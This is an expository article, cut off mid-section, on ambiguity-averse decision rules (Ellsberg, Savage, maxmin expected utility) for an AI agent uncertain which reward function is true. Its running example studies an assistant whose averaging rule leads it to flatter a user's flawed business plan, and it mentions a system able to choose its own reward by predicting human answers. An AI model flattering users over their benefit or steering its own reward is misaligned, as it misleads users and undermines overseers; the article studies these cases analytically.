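# Ambiguity-averse decision rules for agents uncertain about their reward

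## Choosing an action when several reward functions fit the evidence

Ambiguity-averse decision rules are ways of choosing under uncertainty for an agent that has no single set of probabilities it is willing to act on. Economists and statisticians have worked on them since the 1950s, mostly with people and markets in mind. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because training can leave a system's goal uncertain. Developers often train a system by adjusting it to earn more reward, a number that measures how well it has done. A reward function is the rule that assigns this number. Training covers only some situations, and very different reward functions can agree on all of them. An agent that treats each of several such functions as possibly the right one holds *candidate rewards*. It faces the kind of decision problem economists study, since an action may be excellent if one candidate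 is true and worthless if another is.

### Where candidate rewards come from

In CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use to test how trained agents cope with new levels, the player starts at the far left, avoids lava and monsters, and scores 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both candidate reward functions, because they give the same score every time, and more training on such levels will not separate them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all reward functions under which the trained agent's actions have the highest expected reward in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, this set contains functions that reward the coin and functions that reward the end of the level.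 Functions in the set can differ in states the agent never visited, because the definition puts no condition on those states.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour can fail to reveal a unique reward. Representational unidentifiability arises when reward functions differ in little more than notation. For example, doubling every number in a reward function changes no decision, so nobody can tell the original from its double by watching the agent. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that really are different, and the agent has not met a situation that would distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that produce the same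 behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it.

An ordinary trained agent ends up pursuing only one of the two candidates, and it may be the wrong one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a crude policy that moved and jumped rightwards at random and ran into the coin on the way. When the trained agent missed the coin, it carried on to the right-hand wall and jumped up and down there, with the coin visible behind it.

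The same researchers then used their own algorithm to generate the missing candidate. It compared unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. An agent that maximized the average of the two found the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person chose the correct hypothesis after seeing one typical image for each, the resulting agent reached 71.70%. These figures come from a single game and a proprietary algorithm. The improved agent also trained further in the new levels, unlike the ordinary one, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them. The task was also an easy one for averaging, because an agent can usually satisfy both hypotheses by getting the coin and then going right.

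Reward functions that agree on the training data can disagree in new situations. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a system that earns reward whenever a user clicks "I'm happy with that interaction". In the training data, the users who click are almost always the users who smile. Later the system meets smiling users who leave before the survey and bored users who click at random, and it is no longer clear whether the reward was about clicks, smiles or something that underlies both. Further learning can resolve this ambiguity if the system finds a broader feature that includes the old ones as special cases, but it does not always do so. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong said that a concept sometimes has one clear extension to new circumstances, sometimes several, and sometimes a mix of the two.

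An agent can ask people which reward function is correct. In CoinRun a single answer was enough, and *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends questions that best separate candidates that are hard to satisfy together. But people answer slowly compared with the speed at which software acts. The essay also describes a stage at which the system can predict the answer to each question, so choosing the question would in effect mean choosing its own reward. For either reason, an agent will sometimes have to act while the candidates still conflict.

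### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

The orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty begins with a list of *states of the world*, the ways things might be that matter to the decision. An *act* leads to some consequence in each state, and a *utility* function gives every consequence a number. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, writes the expected utility of an act f under probabilities p as

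EU_p(f) = Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s)),

which is the utility of the act in each state times the probability of that state, added up over the states. The theory recommends the act with the highest total.

This leaves open where the probabilities come from when nobody supplies them. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, derived them from choices. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy a short list of postulates, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility with one definite set of probabilities, which an observer can work out from the person's bets. Savage offered the postulates as standards for checking one's own decisions, as one uses logic to check one's beliefs.

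The central postulate is the *sure-thing principle*. Savage introduced it with a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Under the formal version, Savage's P2, if two acts have the same consequence in some states, replacing that consequence with any other shared consequence should not change the preference between the acts. Savage thought that, apart from logic itself, hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

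### Ellsberg's urns

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where one can calculate probabilities or read them off from past frequencies, from *uncertainty*, where one can do neither. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point out that Knight thought people facing uncertainty form an estimate anyway and treat it like any other probability. This is nearly the opposite of the view often credited to him, that choosers under uncertainty have no probabilities in mind at all. If Knight were right, the distinction would make no difference to what anyone chooses, and Savage's theory would cover both cases.

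Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither obey Savage's postulates nor wish to. In one, Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but for either colour, they prefer to bet on Urn II. If these preferences reflected probabilities, red and black would each have a probability below one half in Urn I, which is impossible because the two must add up to one.

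The other case uses one urn and tests the sure-thing principle directly. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
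| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Let r, b and y be their probabilities for red, black and yellow. The first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, whatever the size of the prize. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, under which a payment shared by both bets in a pair should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, as do III and IV, and the two pairs differ only in the amount of that payment.

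Ellsberg put these bets to a number of decision theorists. Some, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the axioms. Others violated them and stood by their choices after thinking it over. Savage himself was in this group, at least for a time. A minority preferred the unknown odds. People were still reluctant to bet on the unknown urn when they could first draw a small sample from it, though somewhat less so.

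The people who made these choices behaved as if they were comparing each bet's lowest possible chance of winning, not its expected utility. That chance was 1/3 against 0 in the first pair and 2/3 against 1/3 in the second. Comparing the worst payments would not explain their choices, because all four bets can pay $0. Ellsberg attributed the pattern to ambiguity, a property of the information behind a probability estimate. Ambiguity is high when the evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, so that the chooser has little confidence in any one of several distributions that seem reasonable. *Ambiguity aversion* is the preference for options with known chances over options with unknown ones, in a pattern that no single probability distribution explains.

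### From states of the world to candidate rewards

To apply these ideas to an agent with candidate rewards R1, R2 and so on, we treat the true reward as the unknown state of the world. The agent's acts are its policies, where a policy π is a full plan of what to do in each situation. Write V_i(π) for the expected total reward of π if R_i is the true reward. To choose between policies, the agent needs only each policy's list of values, V_1(π), V_2(π), and so on. Each V_i already averages over ordinary chance, such as whether a monster is in the way, so the only remaining uncertainty is which value in the list counts. Probabilities over the candidates are called *weights*.

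The translation fits poorly with another of Savage's postulates, which holds that learning the state never reverses a preference between two consequences. Yet "the user is delighted and no better off" is a good outcome if approval is what matters and a poor one if benefit is. Savage dealt with a similar puzzle, in which a person must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic, and the better purchase depends on whether the picnic will be near water, which the person doesn't know. His remedy was to treat experiences as the consequences, such as a refreshing swim or an afternoon on a shadeless beach holding a racket while one's friends swim, rather than the racket itself. The same remedy works for rewards if the consequence is taken to be the value V_i itself, the worth of what happened by the true standard, because more of that is better whichever candidate is true.

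The weights on candidate rewards look much more like the odds in Urn I than the odds in Urn II. If two candidates match the training data perfectly, the data cannot favour either, so any difference in weight has to come from elsewhere. *Reward splintering for AI design* scores a candidate r by exp(−d − c), where d is its distance from the labelled data and c is its complexity. For two perfect matches d is zero, so their relative weight depends entirely on c, and therefore on how the designer chose to measure complexity. A Bayesian can still reply that some weights are better than none and that equal weights are a natural starting point.

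Two simple rules mark out the ground:

- *Averaging*: choose the policy with the highest weighted average of V_1(π), V_2(π), and so on.
- *Worst case*: choose the policy whose lowest value under any candidate is highest.

Averaging over the reward functions amounts to maximizing expected utility, with the weights as probabilities. The worst-case rule is the most cautious form of maxmin expected utility, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989.

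### An example with two candidates

Suppose an assistant gives advice, with R1 measuring the user's approval and R2 the user's benefit. The two always agreed in training because users approved of exactly the advice that helped them. A user then asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. Option A is to praise the plan, and option B is to explain the flaw in terms the user will resent. The default D is behaviour seen in training, such as general guidance on how to check a plan, which pleases and helps the user a little.

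| Option | Value under R1 (approval) | Value under R2 (benefit) | Average, equal weights | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that averages with equal weights chooses A. An agent that follows the worst-case rule chooses D if it must take one of the three and cannot toss a coin between A and B.

No weights would make the averaging agent choose D. If R1 has weight w and R2 has weight 1 − w, option A is worth 10w, which exceeds D's 4 whenever w is above 0.4. Option B is worth 9(1 − w), which exceeds 4 whenever w is below about 0.56. Every possible w meets at least one of these conditions, so A or B always beats D. Like the common choices from Ellsberg's urn, choosing D may look sensible, but no single assignment of probabilities accounts for it.

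The worst-case rule also violates the sure-thing principle. A is worth (10, 0) and fainter praise is worth (7, 0), so both have a lowest value of 0 and the rule ranks them equal. If both also brought a benefit of 8 under the second reward function, they would be worth (10, 8) and (7, 8). Their lowest values would then be 8 and 7, and the rule would rank A higher. Only the shared entry differs between the two cases, and under Savage's principle that should not affect the ranking.

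*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a measure of how far the candidate reward functions have diverged. It takes the weighted average of the best values attainable under each candidate separately, then subtracts the best value attainable under the averaged reward. In this example, with equal weights, the separate bests are 10 and 9, which average 9.5, and the best attainable average is A's 5, so the gap is 4.5. In training the gap was zero, because the same piece of advice was best for both approval and benefit. Once the gap passes some threshold, the essay proposes that the system ask people for guidance or become conservative, at first by using a softened version of the worst-case rule.

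All of this arithmetic assumes that one point of approval is worth as much as one point of benefit, but the training data doesn't establish that they are equal. Doubling every R2 figure would leave R2's ranking of the options unchanged. However, it would raise B's average to 9, compared with 6 for D and 5 for A, so the averaging agent would criticize the plan instead of praising it.

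## The case for averaging the candidate rewards

Suppose someone has fixed the exchange rate between approval and benefit, so that the figures in the example are comparable. The Bayesian procedure is then short. Choose the policy π with the highest average value under weights w_i that add up to one:

Σ_i w_i V_i(π).

When evidence arrives, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability of that evidence if the candidate were true, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose the user with the flawed business plan also asks what could go wrong, and a user who wants benefit is twice as likely to ask this as a user who wants approval. Equal weights then become 1/3 on approval and 2/3 on benefit. Praise (A) is now worth about 3.3 on average, criticism (B) 6 and the default (D) 4, so the agent explains the flaw.

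In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) worked this out for inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They start with a prior, the weights an observer gives the candidate reward functions before seeing evidence, and treat each of the expert's actions as evidence. Under a given reward function, the probability of an action rises exponentially with the long-run reward it leads to. A separate parameter sets how much the observer trusts the expert to choose well.

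### One composite reward

An averaging agent with fixed weights does not need to keep the candidates apart. For a given policy, the expected total reward is a sum over states: how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less, times the reward there. The total is therefore linear in the rewards, and the average of the totals equals the total of the average:

Σ_i w_i V_i(π) = V_R̄(π), where R̄ = Σ_i w_i R_i.

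Ramachandran and Amir used this to prove that the best policy under a distribution over rewards is the optimal policy for the mean reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts the proof to a newer method of learning rewards. In the example, an agent with equal weights behaves exactly like an agent that is certain its user wants half approval and half benefit.

The two agents behave differently when they can learn which reward is right. Suppose asking the user deducts one point. The uncertain agent expects to score 10 or 9 after asking, which averages 8.5 after the deduction. It would get only 5 from praising the plan straight away, so it asks. The agent that is certain of the mixture has no reason to ask. Averaging therefore includes some caution, at least when asking deducts few points.

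A Bayesian can also combine uncertain rewards in other ways. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) looks for a single number to replace an uncertain reward r in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model is trained against a reward model, a learned function that scores its outputs in place of human judgement. One derivation assumes that an output is optimal with probability e^(r/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and averages that probability over the possible values of r. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, uncertainty raises the effective reward above the mean. With β = 10, praise that is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability counts as about 6.2, while D still counts as 4. This agent favours options it is unsure about, which is the opposite of ambiguity aversion. The Bayesian therefore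 needs a reason to average the values themselves, and the usual reason is Savage's theorem.

### Why the sure-thing principle might bind any agent

Savage's theorem gives any agent that obeys his postulates a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. The postulates require that the agent can rank any two acts and that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes. Two candidate rewards alone provide too few states for such a division, but adding the outcome of a finely marked spinner to each state's description provides enough.

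Ambiguity-averse agents violate the sure-thing principle. Its defenders argue that if two policies score the same when benefit is the true reward, the choice between them makes no difference in that case, so only their scores for approval can be a reason to prefer one, however high or low the shared score is. An ambiguity-averse agent will object that the shared score changes how exposed each policy is to the unknown weights, just as the payment on yellow in Ellsberg's urn changes which bet has known odds. The Bayesian answers that only one candidate reward is true, so the agent will end up with one of the listed values and never with the spread between them.

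This argument does not depend on the agent being human. The version of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) written for the online encyclopedia Arbital claims that there are excellent reasons for an artificial intelligence to care about expected utility, beyond academic habit and mathematical convenience. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines a related argument, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that we should expect very capable AI systems to behave as if maximizing expected utility. Even if that prediction is correct, it would not show that a designer who could build an ambiguity-averse system would be wrong to do so.

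### Paranoid Perry, Cautious Caul and the Game of Drawers

Nate Soares criticized worst-case reasoning in a 2014 series on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI. His opponent, whom he calls Sir Percy, follows maxmin expected utility: he chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions is highest. Percy thinks the chance that a coin landed heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. He refuses to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1.10 if it landed heads, because at worst he expects to lose 6 cents, and he refuses the matching ticket on tails for the same reason. But he buys both together, for a certain gain of 10 cents. No single probability of heads can justify refusing each ticket on its own, since at least one must have a positive expected return.

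Soares's first reply was that a Bayesian can make all of Percy's choices, given strange enough beliefs or preferences. Paranoid Perry believes that nature always sets the coin's bias against him after he chooses his bet. Cautious Caul believes that a world exists for every possible bias, with a sliver of himself in each, and he cares only about the sliver facing the worst odds. Both maximize expected utility and choose as Percy does. An agent with candidate rewards that reasoned like Perry would believe that praising the plan makes benefit the true reward and that criticizing it makes approval the true reward.

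In *Knightian uncertainty*, his post objecting to the rule itself, Soares argues that Perry is not even cautious. The Game of Drawers has two boxes with two drawers each. The player must pick a drawer without knowing which box it is in. She has no probabilities for the boxes but trusts the odds within each one.

| Drawer | Box 1 | Box 2 | Lowest expectation | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
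| A | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (expectation $3) | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (expectation $5) | $3 | $4 |
| B | gain $2 | gain $10 | $2 | $6 |

Soares expects most people to take drawer B and a guaranteed few dollars, whereas a maxmin agent takes drawer A and loses $1,000 99% of the time.

He is right that maxmin protects against the worst distribution but not against the worst outcome. The same is true for candidate rewards, because each V_i already averages over ordinary luck. Suppose the assistant had a fourth option worth 600 one time in a hundred and −2 otherwise, under both rewards. Its expected value is 4.02 whichever reward is true, so the worst-case rule prefers it to the default's reliable 4. The rule is therefore the wrong tool for preventing disasters in general.

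The game is less damaging to maxmin, though, when maxmin is compared with averaging. An averaging agent that gives Box 1 a weight above 5/6 also takes drawer A, and so does one that knows it faces Box 1. Defenders of expected utility accept gambles of this kind, and *On expected utility, part 2* argues that it can be fine to predictably lose. The rules differ in that the maxmin agent gives up an expected $5 if the box is Box 2 to gain $1 if it is Box 1, however unlikely Box 1 seems, as long as it stays in the set.

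In a starker example from Soares, a tennis match is over, and the agent's probability that Anabel won ought to be either 0 or 1, but it can't tell which. A maxmin agent would refuse a bet on the player of its choice, even at a billion to one. The assistant's problem has the same structure. If praise were worth a billion under approval and criticism a billion under benefit, the worst-case rule would still pick D, which is worth 4, unless the agent could toss a coin between praise and criticism.

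### Whether caution belongs in the utilities

Soares thinks caution belongs in the conversion of money, or anything else, into utility. He imagines choosing between a certain $100 and a bet on a thousand-sided die that costs him $898 if the die lands on 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The bet is worth a tenth of a cent more on average (he says a dollar, which is the total over all thousand faces). He declines it because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollars help. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the bet at once, since they would already include the regret, the lost sleep and everything else he cares about.

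This argument makes the Game of Drawers somewhat less troubling. The 99% chance of losing $1,000 is alarming because the stakes are in dollars. If they were in utilities, Soares would have to say that the numbers already include the pain of losing. A maxmin agent can convert dollars into utilities just as a Bayesian can, and it too would choose drawer B if it disliked large losses enough.

The larger difficulty is that a designer can build caution into a utility function only if they know the function. If D's steady 4 is really better than an even chance of 10 or 0, the designer should adjust the values so that D has the higher average. But V_i is supposed to measure what an outcome is worth if R_i is the true reward, and training left open whether 10 is two and a half times as good as 4.

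Stuart Armstrong has tried to show that averaging can produce caution without this knowledge. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables with diminishing returns. The agent knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the others, but not which 100. If it maximizes the average of the five, it ignores everything else. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105 that matter, it spreads its spending but neglects variables that cost 40 times as much to raise. Armstrong then defines utility as the *lowest* of the 105, to reflect the idea that losing any one thing people value could be ruinous. Once about 40 variables are expensive, at least one of them almost certainly matters, and the agent spends on all 1,005. It still maximizes expected utility but behaves very much like a worst-case agent. But the caution comes from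 the minimum that Armstrong put inside every candidate, so the example works only for a designer who already knows that human values take that form.

His later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, turns this into a general argument, which he admits he has not fully proved. Any good reason for taking the minimum over several utility functions is also information about how bad certain losses are, and a Bayesian can use that information to improve the mixture. The mixture can then weigh those losses against other gains, which the minimum cannot do. He allows that people may be so bad at describing their own preferences that taking the minimum is safer in practice. A commenter added a case where it makes sense to plan for the worst distribution, because an opponent chooses it by placing landmines where they will do the most harm.

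Abram Demski had already questioned whether mixtures offer much protection. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he points out that an average of several slightly wrong utility functions is itself slightly wrong, and that hard optimization may exploit its errors too. A candidate's weight determines how readily the agent trades it off against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a minimum. If the true utility has a weight below one half, it can end up as low as possible when that raises enough of the others. In the assistant's case, equal weights lead to praise, which is worth nothing if the true reward is benefit. A commenter defending averaging replied that the true utility is sacrificed this way only when it is roughly linear in resources, and that the mixture would protect it if neglecting it caused steep losses. Demski agreed that his argument needs some further assumption, but was unsure which.

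Soares accepts maxmin as a rule of thumb. He writes that an ideal reasoner has no use for it, but that people have "misplaced all our utility labels" and face choices about money, time and friendship, most of which have diminishing returns. He adds that people are overconfident. An agent with candidate rewards fits this description well. Its numbers stand for clicks or approval, nobody has checked them as measures of worth, and it may be overconfident about situations unlike its training. Soares's concession therefore includes much of the practical case for a worst-case rule in a system people could build now. It doesn't make the rule correct in principle, since he would tell the agent to treat the right conversion from its numbers to worth as uncertain and average over that too. The agent would then need weights for the possible conversions as well as for the rewards.

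### Where the weights come from

Soares also objects that maxmin divides the agent's uncertainty arbitrarily, assuming the worst about one part and gambling freely on the rest. This division is easier to justify for candidate rewards than for tennis matches. An agent may have good frequency data on how users react to criticism but none on which reward is true, because its training data fit both rewards equally well. The division is still not sharp, because the agent may also have little evidence about its users, and a designer must decide whether to treat that uncertainty as ambiguity too.

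A Bayesian doesn't have to decide which candidate rewards to count and which to exclude, but must justify the weight given to each. Soares answers that inaction is also a choice, so an agent has to settle on its best estimate and act. But a maxmin agent also acts, so the need to choose does not by itself show that an agent should base its choice on a single set of weights. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they can imagine, perhaps including some that AI might cause, though it also identifies serious problems with the worst-case rule.

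Savage's theorem is little help to a designer because it recovers probabilities from preferences an agent already has, and an agent under construction has no preferences between A, B and D until someone supplies the weights or some other rule. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no information, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably carry little reward, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few distinct goals. These priors are sensible for different problems, and they can give different weights to the same candidates.

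More data that fit both rewards equally well would not change the ratio of their weights. Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how the designer counts the candidates. Suppose she splits "benefit" into financial benefit and peace of mind, and each gives the three options the same values that "benefit" did. Equal weights on the three candidates now put 1/3 on approval and 2/3 on the two kinds of benefit, and the averaging agent switches from praising the plan to criticizing it, although nobody has learned anything new about the user.

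## The case for maximizing the worst-case value

A designer who cannot defend any single weighting can give the agent a set of weightings and have it judge each policy by the one that is worst for that policy. Judging decisions by their worst case is an old idea in statistics, associated with Abraham Wald. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a short list of conditions on preferences that hold exactly when someone chooses by maxmin expected utility, as Savage had done for expected utility.

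### The six axioms

In their framework, an act gives a lottery with known odds in each state, so acts can be mixed. The mixture αf + (1−α)g gives, in every state, f's lottery with probability α and g's lottery otherwise. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. The notation f ≿ g means that f is at least as good as g, f ≻ g means that f is better, and f ~ g means that they are equally good.

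| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h | The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are consistent with one another |
| Certainty independence | For constant h and 0 < α < 1: f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1−α)h ≻ αg + (1−α)h | Mixing both acts with the same constant act does not change their ranking |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1−α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1−β)h for some α and β between 0 and 1 | No act is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles a comparison |
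| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ~ g and 0 < α < 1, then αf + (1−α)g ≿ f | A mixture of two equally good acts is no worse than either |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent between everything |

The theorem states that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions such that f ≿ g whenever

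min_{p∈C} Σ_s p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ min_{p∈C} Σ_s p(s)·u(g(s)),

and only then. "Convex" means that C contains every average of its members. If C has only one member, the rule is expected utility, so a Bayesian satisfies all of these axioms too.

The assistant from the earlier example illustrates the new condition, certainty independence. Suppose the weight on approval can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on benefit. Praise (A), with values (10, 0), is then worth at least 3, and criticism (B), with values (0, 9), is worth at least 2.7, so A ranks above B. Mix each of them half and half with the default D, which is worth 4 under both rewards and is therefore a constant act. The mixtures have values (7, 2) and (2, 6.5), and their lowest weighted averages are 3.5 and 3.35. A still ranks above B because mixing halves both original minimums and adds 2, which cannot change their order.

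Mixing A and B with an option whose value is not constant can reverse their ranking. Fainter praise is worth (7, 0). Half A and half fainter praise is worth (8.5, 0), or 2.55 at worst, while half B and half fainter praise is worth (3.5, 4.5), or 3.8 at worst. Mixing helps B more because fainter praise has value in the case where B has none. The full independence axiom of expected utility rules out this reversal, but certainty independence allows it.

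Ellsberg's Urn I illustrates uncertainty aversion. If the chooser believes that between 30% and 70% of the balls are red, a bet on red has at least a 30% chance of winning, and so does a bet on black. As Machina and Siniscalchi point out, a half-and-half mixture of the two bets has exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds. The axiom requires only that the mixture be no worse than either bet. Someone with a single probability for red who was indifferent between the bets would also be indifferent to mixing them, so they satisfy the axiom too. A and B complement each other in a similar way, though people disagree about whether an agent can get the benefit by tossing a real coin.

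*Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility* (2025) weakens uncertainty aversion and keeps the other axioms. The agent then needs a collection of sets of probabilities, and it values an act at the lower of two figures, the highest worst-case value across the sets and the lowest best-case value across them. Taking the minimum over a single set therefore depends on the full-strength axiom.

### From the axioms to a set of weights

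The proof first turns preferences into a formula for rating lists of values. Among constant acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function for lotteries. Every act has an equally good constant act, whose utility we use as the act's rating. By monotonicity, the rating depends only on the act's utility in each state, so we can write it as a function I of the list of these utilities. For the assistant with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, I(10, 0) = 3.

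The axioms give I three properties:

- I is monotone, so raising entries in the list never lowers the rating.
- I(ka) = kI(a) for any k ≥ 0, and adding a constant c to every entry raises the rating by exactly c. Both facts follow from certainty independence.
- I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). If a and b have the same rating, uncertainty aversion makes their half-and-half mixture at least as good as either, and doubling the mixture gives the result. If a has the higher rating, add the difference to every entry of b, apply the first case, and subtract the difference again.

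*Decision-making under risk* (2023) follows the same steps for payoffs spread over infinitely many states.

The last step recovers C from the shape of I. With two candidate rewards, each policy is a point on a graph, with V_1 on one axis and V_2 on the other. The points with a rating of at least 3 form a convex region, and A lies on its edge. A separation theorem guarantees a line through A with the whole region on one side, here 0.3V_1 + 0.7V_2 = 3. Its coefficients are nonnegative because I is monotone, and they sum to one because of how I treats constants, so they form a weighting. Under this weighting, A is worth exactly its rating, and no other policy is worth less than its own rating. Repeating this step for every policy and collecting the weightings gives C, and each policy's rating is its lowest value over C.

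The utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit, and C is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts. If two different closed convex sets represented the same preferences, some weighting would belong to only one of them. A second separation argument would then produce an act with a different minimum under each set, so the sets would imply different preferences between that act and some constant act. Uniqueness depends on requiring C to be convex, because a set containing only the weights 0.3 and 0.7 leads to the same choices as the whole interval between them. C describes only how the agent chooses. An agent that acts on weights from 0.3 to 0.7 may have evidence that allows 0.1 to 0.9 and have decided to leave out the extremes.

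*Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) derives the maxmin rule without lotteries. It measures utility with "standard sequences", which are series of outcomes spaced at equal steps of utility. Savage's theorem needs a very large number of states, but this paper's theorem holds for any number above one, so it applies even when an agent has only two candidate rewards.

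### How the size of the set changes the choice

The guaranteed value of a policy π is the lowest value of Σ_i w_i V_i(π) over a set C of weightings, where w_i is the weight on candidate reward i and V_i(π) is the policy's value under that reward. Praise is worth 10 under the approval reward and 0 under the other candidate, so its guaranteed value is ten times the lowest weight on approval in C. This value rises from 0 to 5 as C shrinks from every possible weighting to equal weights alone.

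| Weight on approval | A (praise) | B (criticism) | D (default) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | D |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 4 | D |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 | 2.7 | 4 | D |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | A or D |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 only | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | A |

D has the highest worst-case value when C contains both a weight on approval below 0.4, which counts against praise, and one above about 0.56, which counts against criticism. No single weight counts against both, so the averaging agent never chose D.

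Critics object that one candidate determines the choice under this rule, which is true when C contains every weighting but need not be true of a narrower set. If C contains every weighting, an answer worth 1,000 under approval and 3.9 under benefit loses to the default, because its lowest average puts all the weight on benefit. If the weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, the same answer is worth at least 302.73 and ranks well above the default. Soares's tennis match, where an agent following the rule refuses a bet at a billion to one, also depends on a set that runs from 0 to 1.

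A convenient way to limit C is to give each candidate a minimum weight. If approval and benefit must each get at least 0.3, then 0.4 is left over, and the rule puts all of it on whichever candidate gives the policy its lowest value:

guaranteed value = 0.3V_1 + 0.3V_2 + 0.4 × min(V_1, V_2).

Both candidates now always get some weight, and the worse one gets extra. In Choquet expected utility, a closely related model, probabilities need not add up to one. Machina and Siniscalchi interpret the leftover as probability that the person does not know how to allocate. The model's uncertainty-averse form is a special case of maxmin.

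*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) shows that, with at least three states, two added conditions reduce maxmin to the pure worst case. The conditions, state symmetry and independence of irrelevant information, apply to acts with definite outcomes. Together they make the agent indifferent between winning a prize in every state but one and winning it in only one state. Let m be the lowest weight that C gives to any single state. Winning in one state then has a guaranteed chance of m. For winning in all states but one to be no better, C must allow the excluded state a weight of 1 − m. The other states, of which there are at least two, would then share a total weight of m while each had at least m, so m must be zero. C then contains certainty of each state, and therefore every weighting. A designer who prefers a policy that succeeds under nine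 candidates out of ten to one that succeeds under a single candidate has a good reason to choose a smaller set.

However, with minimum weights, the agent's choice again depends on how the designer counts the candidates, as it does with averaging. If she splits benefit in two, as before, and requires a weight of at least 0.3 on each of the three candidates, praise still guarantees 3, but criticism now guarantees 5.4, because the two kinds of benefit together always get at least 0.6. The agent switches from the default to criticism, whereas the pure worst-case rule would choose the default with or without the split. To avoid the switch, the designer has to set the minimum for benefit as a whole and then divide it, so she has to judge which candidates are versions of the same thing.

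### Known outcomes with uncertain value

Like Savage's theory, maxmin over states needs outcomes whose ranking does not change with the state, as Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues note of their monotonicity axiom. Using the values V_i as the outcomes meets this condition, but one can also put the uncertainty in the utility function from the start.

Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, did so. His agent knows the odds of every outcome but has a set U of utility functions, and it prefers lottery p to lottery q when p has the higher minimum expected utility:

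p ≿ q exactly when min_{u∈U} E_p[u] ≥ min_{u∈U} E_q[u].

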